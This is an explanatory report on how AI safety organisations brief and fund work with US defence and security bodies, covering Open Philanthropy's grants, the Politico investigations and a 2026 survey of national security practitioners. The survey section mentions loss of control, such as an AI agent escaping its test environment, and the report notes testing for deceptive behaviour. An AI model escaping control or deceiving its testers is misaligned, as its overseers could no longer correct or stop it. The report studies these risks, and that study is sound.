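# How AI safety organisations work with defence and national security decision-makers, and where their aims conflict

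## What AI safety organisations want from defence and security officials

An AI safety organisation is one whose stated aims include reducing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most are nonprofits, such as think tanks and research groups, but a few are government institutes that test AI models or companies that build them. They worry about misuse, where a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and about loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. These organisations now brief, advise and lobby national security institutions and test models for them, especially in the United States and Britain. One such organisation, the developer Anthropic, has fought in court against the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

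Broadly, AI safety organisations want officials to test AI systems before relying on them, protect the most capable models from theft, keep people in command of weapons, and prepare for accidents as well as attacks. Many also want governments to talk to rival states about the dangers of AI. Officials already want some of these measures for their own reasons and resist others.

### Safety and security

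AI safety, broadly defined, means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI security means protecting people, states and AI systems against deliberate adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws a sharper distinction based on intent, classing unintended harm as a safety problem and attacks as a security problem. The paper illustrates this with a message sent down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption, but a forger can recompute it, so the sender and receiver need a secret key to detect forgery. On this definition, a criminal tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code is a security problem, although many safety organisations would consider preventing such misuse part of their work.

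AI safety organisations and security officials both want to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards, so the theft is a security breach that could also leave a dangerous model running without safeguards, which safety researchers fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence, called the theft of such weights by China or another adversary the scenario that "most keeps me up at night", as quoted in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his essay. Safety evaluators also support tighter security. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the policy lead of a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities proposed that the test results should trigger stricter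 information security at the developer.

Safety and security differ when a system fails without an attacker. An AI system might misread a sensor on an electricity grid or identify the wrong target on a battlefield purely because it is unreliable. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. Safety and security always overlap to some extent, though. Lin and colleagues point out that a hijacked car can crash, and that a model that relies too readily on its inputs is easier to manipulate.

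Defence engineers use "safety" in a still older sense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains that, for them, it means keeping a system from harming its surroundings in a particular use, to a standard set in advance. On one such scale, the strictest grade allows a safety function to fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed. Claims that a language model is "aligned", meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, rarely come with such a number. A safety researcher and a military test engineer can therefore agree that a system must be safe but have quite different evidence in mind.

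### Who decides on the security side

Power over military and intelligence uses of AI is spread across several offices, and each can do different things.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pentagon policy office | Set department-wide policy and shape doctrine, including on autonomous weapons |
| Pentagon technology and buying offices | Choose suppliers, sign contracts and set their terms |
| Pentagon testing offices | Judge whether a system works as intended |
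| Intelligence agencies | Collect information on threats, classify it, and choose which outsiders see it |
| White House staff | Draft executive orders and security memoranda, and coordinate the agencies |
| Armed services committees in Congress | Write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy |
| Appropriations committees in Congress | Provide or withhold the money |

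Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, now holds much of the Pentagon's authority over AI. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's main AI office, under him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* lists the other bodies that now answer to him, including the Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* describes the Defense Innovation Unit as bringing in commercial technology and DARPA as developing technology that only the military needs. The Test Resource Management Center also answers to Michael, so the official whose job is to speed up adoption oversees part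 of the testing system. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) in May that the reorganisation had allowed his office to move much faster.

The Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January, shows how far these powers reach. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth ordered contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a purchased model for any legal purpose without further limits from the supplier. He also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. This matters to anyone who wants a lasting safeguard, because the board can waive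 an internal testing rule but not one that Congress has written into law.

### The 2018 debate

People in the AI safety field were arguing about whether to approach defence and security offices years before the present wave of military AI. Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated the question in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, at the 2018 conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Leung studied relations between technology firms and security agencies. Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank with long experience of nuclear policy.

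Baum favoured engaging with defence and security officials. The standard objection is that officials who are told AI could take over the world and kill everyone will hear only the part about taking over the world. Baum replied that officials had already seen the idea in headlines and mostly dismissed it. He preferred to talk about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm. That warning applies to autonomous weapons as much as to superintelligence, officials readily accept it, and it is unlikely to push them in a bad direction.

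Leung did not oppose all contact with security agencies, but she saw many more ways for it to go wrong than right. She thought the agencies were better at acquiring the technology than her colleagues assumed. She also doubted that they could take in a warning about long-term risk without using it to seek military advantage, and she could find no case in which they had done so. Baum replied that the agencies contain all sorts of people and that outsiders could find the receptive ones by patiently building relationships. Leung doubted that outsiders could pick the right people, or that a careful message would stay intact as it passed up the hierarchy.

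The main question is what happens to a message after the meeting, and Hegseth's memo gives Leung's side some support. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was using the safety field's vocabulary without adopting its priorities. It would be a stretch to blame safety advocates for that, since Hegseth had plenty of other reasons to want speed, and his memo is weak evidence of what the officials below him think.

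### The case for engagement

Put as an argument, the case runs roughly like this:

- Premise 1: Defence and intelligence bodies will field powerful AI whether or not safety organisations talk to them.
- Premise 2: They hold threat information and money that outsiders cannot match.
- Premise 3: They have a culture of testing equipment before they depend on it.
- Premise 4: Their choices bind the companies that develop AI.
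- Conclusion: Organisations that want to reduce harm from advanced AI should try to influence these bodies.

It is now hard to dispute that these bodies will field powerful AI. In March 2025 Leicht could still argue, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, that Pentagon involvement was slight, with contracts making up a tiny part of the defence budget. By January 2026 the Pentagon had opened a platform offering generative AI to its 3 million personnel. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

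*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement on information. It argues that government must itself assess what the worst people and states could do with the best models, and what could happen if people lost control of a misaligned one. Private testers can do part of this, but some tests and countermeasures may require classified intelligence, law enforcement records or data from government sensors. The paper also says companies "should not grade their own homework". It proposes that evaluators inform decisions about the balance between risk and benefit, and that elected government make those decisions.

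The military has a culture of testing, but applies it unevenly. Military engineers use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check whether a system meets its specification and whether it does its job in the field without unacceptable risk. Baum cites the new American stealth bomber, which would be able to fly without a crew, though planners expected to keep a human aboard whenever it carried nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether such habits extend to language models. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was set up to work out how to evaluate these models, was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" with few published details on testing.

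Defence officials can bind AI developers through contracts, since a clause such as "any lawful use" applies to every company that wants the Pentagon's business. Military safety standards can also set precedents for civilian ones. Zelikow and colleagues add that developers could be held liable in court. A government institute's finding that a model's catastrophic risks outweighed its usefulness would expose the model's developer to enormous liability.

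Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the influence doing more good than harm. Critics focus their objections on this assumption.

### The case against

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that engagement has already sped up military adoption of AI and lowered its standards. They say AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify deploying systems that older defence standards would reject, and have also loosened the meaning of safety terms. A safety case used to be a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI developers now apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without setting a threshold. An officer responsible for managing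 risk may recognise the term and approve a system that only appears safe, and outside experts thus lend credibility to decisions that others have already made.

They document well how the terms have shifted. Their explanation of the cause is less convincing, because they treat commercial developers and safety nonprofits largely as one group and do not establish that the Pentagon would have moved more slowly without the nonprofits.

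A different objection is to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national security. Doing so brings resources and urgency, but also secrecy and exceptional powers. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an actor with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a valued object, usually the nation, and an audience accepts that ordinary rules no longer apply. When the object is humanity as a whole, scholars call this macrosecuritisation. In 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press, they found that technical organisations mostly described a danger to humanity. Government texts were split between treating AI as a threat, with a named adversary and urgent measures, and treating it as a risk, with regulation and monitoring. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the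 language of risk, though an analysis of texts cannot show which approach produces better policy.

When a safety organisation warns officials about a danger to humanity, they may treat it as a danger to the nation and naturally respond by trying to get ahead of other countries. *Against Aschenbrenner* bases this claim on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who examined ten issues, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Great powers tended to fail to address the common danger when they framed the issue as a matter of national survival. Protecting the ozone layer was among the successes. But Leung noted in 2018 that the ozone treaty cost states almost nothing, so the low cost may explain that success just as well as framing does.

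Leicht's objection is more practical. Once AI policy becomes a security matter, officials can tell outside experts that they lack access to the real facts, and the secrecy is very hard to undo. He adds that safety advocates have a motive to encourage the shift, since Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product may accept rules for a strategic one. Companies have motives too, and according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), large AI firms adopted the security framing in their submissions on the federal AI Action Plan. The paper argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. Zelikow and colleagues would presumably answer that the state has to assess the threats anyway, and will do it badly without outside knowledge.

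### Arguing for safety directly, or through other aims

Governments' interest in AI safety has risen and fallen sharply. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. At its successor in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. With officials who don't want to discuss safety, an organisation can still argue for it directly, or link it to something they already want.

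The direct route depends on premises that many officials do not accept. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that governments have very little agreement on what human-level AI is, whether anyone could build it soon, or whether building it would be good. The argument can still enter defence discussions. In a talk entitled *National Security & Defense*, a speaker took up the view of Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, that developers should not build systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence unless they can guarantee to keep them secure.

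Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, sees room for both routes and for a third, which is to draft proposals now for when interest returns. She says proposals that serve other aims must serve them "genuinely", and warns against introducing safety measures under false pretences. Her examples of suitable proposals are AI-assisted vaccine development, government capacity to monitor what AI can do, and preparation for crises such as AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. A fair test is whether an official who cared nothing for the safety argument would still want the policy. Such an official would readily support protecting model weights but not a general slowdown in development.

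Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, is harsher about rebranding. Officials will notice when the head of "AI security" makes the same requests he made last year as head of "AI safety", and Leicht asks which of those requests advocates are willing to drop. If they keep them all, the new name only hides an unchanged agenda, but dropping enough to be welcome may mean no longer asking for action on dangers that no adversary causes.

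### Four kinds of conflict

The most visible conflict is between speed and caution. Serious testing takes time and can lead to a system being rejected. Hegseth wants commanders to treat the pace of adoption as a decisive measure of performance, which leaves little tolerance for delay or rejection.

The conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny is harder to see from outside. Security agencies classify information for good reasons, and some dangerous findings should not circulate. But Khlaaf and Myers West observe that military classification adds to the companies' own secrecy, so independent researchers may be unable to check either the model or its use. A safety organisation that accepts access on these terms may learn a great deal that it cannot tell the public.

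Defence buyers and safety organisations also disagree about how a model may be used. Pentagon buyers want it available for anything the law permits. Some safety organisations, including developers, want firmer limits because they think the law leaves gaps or because they do not trust the model with some tasks.

Officials and AI safety organisations disagree over whether to compete or cooperate with China, and safety organisations also disagree among themselves. Officials generally want to stay ahead of China, but the dangers of accidents and loss of control give the United States and China a reason to talk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looks for topics the two countries could discuss without revealing much of value. Exchanges on risk management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and how to run a safety institute are less likely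 to help Chinese developers than technical cooperation is.

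## How safety organisations divide the work in Washington

In 2018 Leung doubted that outsiders could find the right people inside the security agencies. From 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded organisations whose staff had already worked in those agencies. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It launched a think tank under a former intelligence official, and later made a series of gifts to the research institute RAND and started a fellowship that puts technical specialists into Congress and federal agencies. Journalists and Republican politicians have accused it of buying influence over AI policy, and the accusation is partly true.

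### CSET, RAND and Horizon

In January 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received a founding grant of $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His team included a former CIA China analyst, a former chief judge of the military's top appeals court and a former Pentagon official for cyber policy. Helen Toner joined from Open Philanthropy and became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

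Open Philanthropy's reasons were close to Baum's case for engagement. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that national security officials think too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy agreed, and thought that pursuing superiority could make accidents and arms races much worse. But it also worried that useful advice on advanced AI might not yet be possible, and that a think tank that drew attention to AI as a security matter might lead to harmful regulation. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, because so much depended on him.

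He left for the White House in March 2021, and the support grew. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists $8 million for CSET in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.9 million over three years. A report on CSET's website puts the later grant at $42 million and the total since 2019 at more than $100 million, which fits the sum of the three grants.

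Matheny became head of RAND after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which he put into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work and, in October 2023, another $10.5 million, part of which went to a new centre for China studies. Later gifts were $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*), $6 million (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*) and $2.5 million (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). The six gifts total $41 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

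The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship, which its founders first ran as consultants to Open Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Open Philanthropy's initial funding at $2.9 million and Good Ventures' donations in 2023 at $11.8 million. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and planned to place another 35 that year, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* (2026) gives a figure of 150, which counts people whom any of Horizon's programmes helped into policy work.

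Fellows now earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year for one or two years, according to a notice at Rutgers University. In July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a new, more senior level for people with 12 or more years' experience, who will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

### Who does what

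Several other organisations do work that CSET, RAND and Horizon do not. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, in London, test AI models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute press for legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology brings officials and companies together, as it did earlier on ransomware. Like CSET and RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a small and fairly new think tank, does policy research. So does the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945.

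| Function | Typical organisations | Audience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Coefficient Giving | Nonprofits and universities | Grants and gifts |
| Placing people | Horizon | Congressional offices, agencies, think tanks | Trained specialists for one or two years |
| Policy research | CSET, RAND, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Federation of American Scientists | Officials and committee staff | Reports, briefings, testimony, draft text |
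| Technical evaluation | METR, Apollo Research | AI developers and government testers | Test results and testing methods |
| Legislative advocacy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Members of Congress and the public | Proposed bills, lobbying, campaigns |
| Convening | Institute for Security and Technology | Officials, companies, researchers | Private meetings and joint reports |

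Open Philanthropy planned some of this division of work. It set out to create CSET, whose founding goals included preparing staff and students for important policy jobs. It then funded the launch of Horizon, whose co-founder and senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. RAND's training programme does a similar job. No single person or organisation planned the rest. RAND and the Federation of American Scientists are decades older than Open Philanthropy's interest in AI, and the testing and advocacy groups had their own founders.

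Funding has since linked many of these organisations, apparently more by habit than by design. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, listed CSET among its donors in 2022–23. The top bracket of the same list includes Open Philanthropy, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and an office of the US Air Force. Horizon also makes grants, including $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Some groups do several jobs. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, does research and advocacy and now has a defence arm, the Frontier Security Institute.

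### Why the work is split

Tax law explains much of the division between research and advocacy. An American charity must either keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its work or opt for a spending cap, which never exceeds $1 million a year. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, and excludes balanced analysis of a bill and advice to the White House on an executive order. A group that wants to campaign for bills without these limits can register as a "social welfare" organisation, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did, but its donors then lose their tax deduction.

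CSET's *Funding Policy* bars the organisation from advocating policies or lobbying for specific actions, but allows its publications to include a researcher's view of which actions would improve security. A CSET analyst can therefore brief a committee on a problem and say what would help, and an advocacy group can then ask the same committee to vote for it.

Security clearances also divide the field. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each application. Most safety nonprofits have no sponsor, so their staff cannot read the classified threat assessments that officials rely on. Specialists who take jobs at an agency can get clearances through it, so placing people there is more valuable than writing another report. Horizon's career programme includes professional advice on clearances.

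RAND has access that the newer groups lack. It operates several federally funded research and development centres, one of which, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, is mentioned in Senator Ted Cruz's letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The government funds these centres for long-term research and gives them sensitive data that ordinary contractors never see. In exchange, the centres must stay independent and avoid conflicts of interest. RAND itself is a private nonprofit, so it can also accept philanthropic gifts. Critics object that an institution officials treat almost as part of the government also takes money from a donor with strong views on AI.

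All these organisations need to look non-partisan, because any of them could lose its audience at the next election. Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, by the Washington Examiner's count, and at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Moskovitz's 2016 pledge of $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump makes this harder, because Republicans can still hold it against CSET and Horizon whatever internal rules they adopt.

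### The Politico investigations

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators who led on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

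The critics Politico cited made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Others saw a financial motive, since Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if licensing kept small competitors out. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the CSET grant and several of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called placing such fellows in Congress a conflict of interest.

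Those named denied the accusation. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. RAND and CSET said that no funder influenced their findings. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller companies. Several of the congressional offices said that senior staff directed the fellows' work.

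An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, found by Politico, weakens the denial about screening. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The funder seems to have wanted sympathetic applicants at the start, without insisting on them.

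Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune, went too far in writing that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly", since Politico took many of its facts from the websites of Open Philanthropy and Horizon. Horizon's more recent funding is harder to trace. The largest gifts listed for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both are donor-advised funds, which pass on donors' money without naming the donors in the filing.

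### From a private proposal to an executive order

Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, covered the White House. Using both investigations, a reader can trace one proposal most of the way from an analyst's draft to an official text.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, wrote the draft, a detailed plan to license the development of advanced AI. He was circulating it in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift. He told contacts at another philanthropic network that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the plan was unfinished, but congressional staff saw it months before the public could criticise it.

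On 19 September Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on threats from advanced technology. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico reported, according to Cruz's letter, that Alstott and his colleagues also gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on Section 4 of the coming executive order on AI. According to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Politico's evidence for RAND's role came from an AI researcher and a recording of a RAND meeting.

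President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Section 4 required companies developing the most capable general-purpose models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. It did not require them to hold a licence, which had been the central demand of the April plan. Cruz claims that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony, but he supports this only with a footnote in which he invites readers to compare the two documents.

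Other organisations worked with the order once it was finished. CSET's researchers added it to their public database of AI rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* included the reporting duty in a larger scheme, in which a coordinator would receive warnings about dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agency responsible for acting. Evaluators such as METR were already developing the kind of test whose results the order required. Horizon's part is hard to identify, because the fellows Politico described in most detail worked for Congress, which had no vote on the order.

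RAND played down its role. A spokesman said it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Yet Matheny had said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Both statements can be true if his staff did the drafting, but then we can infer very little about RAND's role from the denial.

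An April 2024 RAND paper warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider legislation. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How far the charge holds

Proving that Open Philanthropy steered policy would require an instruction from the funder, a grant that depended on reaching a certain conclusion, or official text that would have been different without its money. No such instruction or grant has come to light. The executive order is the best candidate for changed text. RAND staff helped write it soon after RAND received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, and the section they worked on dealt with the funder's main concern.

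But the White House was already moving that way. It had obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from seven AI companies in July 2023, and it might well have written a reporting rule without RAND's help. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in the order, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the entry in CSET's AGORA database, lists privacy, discrimination and lost jobs among its subjects. Raji had feared that lawmakers would neglect such harms, but attention to catastrophic risk did not keep them out of this order, at least.

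The financial motive is the weakest part of the case. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, although critics expected his company to profit from it. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from his Anthropic shares to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity. That removes his personal gain, though the charity still has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

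A better-supported charge is that the funder shaped policy by choosing people. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny in 2019 partly because it thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It did not need to tell him what to write because he already agreed with it, and RAND's rules against donor interference would not cover this kind of influence. Donors of every kind do the same, and Politico's own critics compared the network to the one built by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. David Skaggs, who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This modest remedy is probably the right one, because both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that Congress was short of technical staff, and banning outside fellows would have left it with fewer.

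### Republican attacks and continued access

Conservatives soon took up the charge, but with a different concern. The critics quoted in Politico had worried that safety groups would protect big companies from stricter rules, while The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) complained in April 2024 that Open Philanthropy was building a "pipeline" of effective altruists into the government to impose rules by fiat. Cruz's letter that September went further and tied RAND's work on AI to what he called a censorship campaign. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

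Some of this hostility entered the White House with Trump. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. He kept opposing new rules after leaving that post. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump in May 2026 not to sign an order under which the government would test new models before release. Kahn also found that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI, so a Republican who dislikes effective altruists may still support safety testing.

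The personnel law has remained a target. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) described how Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the documents show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so no private donor was paying for a White House adviser. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

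Despite this, the organisations still have access to government. Horizon still lists the Pentagon among the places where it has put fellows. CSET (2026) reports that in 2025 its staff regularly advised military leaders and directly informed the Pentagon's AI policies, but does not say which ones. Its most prominent study that year examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the study. A CSET analyst said that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan contained promising ideas that CSET had recommended earlier.

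Republican lawmakers have also continued to take Horizon fellows. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had one in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, an August 2025 bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but received no answer.

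## A survey of 111 national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts in the United States. It is the fullest evidence so far on whether officials share the worries of the people briefing them. Most respondents expect human-level AI within about a decade, want people to keep control of nuclear weapons, and see a real chance of losing control of AI. But nearly all of them had already worked on AI policy, and a safety organisation paid for the survey.

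### Who answered, and how

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the survey with money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions. IST began writing the questionnaire in January 2026, revised it until March with advice from the forecasters and other specialists, and then piloted it. It invited 350 people, found through professional contacts and respondents' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 of them completed the survey, 16 in an interview and the rest online. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and each respondent could claim $150.

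The respondents included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals. About 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the Pentagon figure as nearly half of all respondents, but it was about 45 people, or 41% of the full sample.

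Everyone answered the questions on general risks, warfare and policy. Only people with relevant expertise answered those on cybersecurity (42 people), nuclear weapons (42) and chemical and biological weapons (25). IST calculated each percentage from the valid answers to that question, so the percentages for the general questions are based on 111 people or somewhat fewer.

IST changed little in the data. It kept the responses of seven people who had chosen "unsure" or a similar option alongside a definite answer. The forecasts needed more correction. Respondents had to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and those years should run from early to late. Two people had clearly reversed the order, so IST turned their answers round. Another 17, about one respondent in seven, had given years in an impossible order, and IST kept only their middle answer. These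 errors suggest that many respondents were not used to stating probabilities.

### Threats, timelines and loss of control

Respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to national security, and 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI tied for third, with 39% each.

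Respondents expected AI to advance quickly. Their median best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. For AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, the median was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never happen. Only 5% were very confident that there would be reliable warning signs before human-level AI arrived, while 39% were confident and another 39% were sceptical.

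Most respondents (87%) put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. This wide spread suggests that respondents had different events in mind. Some may have imagined a single AI agent escaping its test environment, and others a permanent loss of human authority.

Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore think people could lose control of AI without mass deaths. A safety advocate would be misreading the 87% figure by citing it as agreement with the case for extinction risk.

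### How the 61% figure works

The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. IST compared each respondent's estimate of the risk with the highest risk they thought society should tolerate for the sake of leading in AI. Respondents chose both answers from a list of ranges. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 3% would choose "1% to under 5%". If she chose "less than 1%" as the highest tolerable risk, IST would count her as above her limit. Someone with the same estimate who would accept a 10% risk would count as below.

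IST could make this comparison for only 56 people, about half the sample, partly because 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Of the 56, 45% (about 25 people) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% (9 people) in the same range and 39% (22 people) in a lower one. The first two groups together make up 61%, or about 34 people.

The 61% includes the 16% who picked the same range for their estimate of the risk and for the limit they would accept. Some of them may consider the risk tolerable, as the colonel would if she accepted a 4% risk. Anyone who picked the lowest range as their limit also counts towards the 61%, whatever their estimate, and the most common limit, below 1%, was at or near the bottom of the form. The clearest result is therefore that 45% put the risk above their limit, which is not a majority. A caption in the appendix nevertheless says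 that most experts do. The press release, IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% without mentioning that the figure excludes half the sample.

Even the smaller number means that about 25 people, most of them presumably with careers in government, think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should accept.

### Weapons and human control

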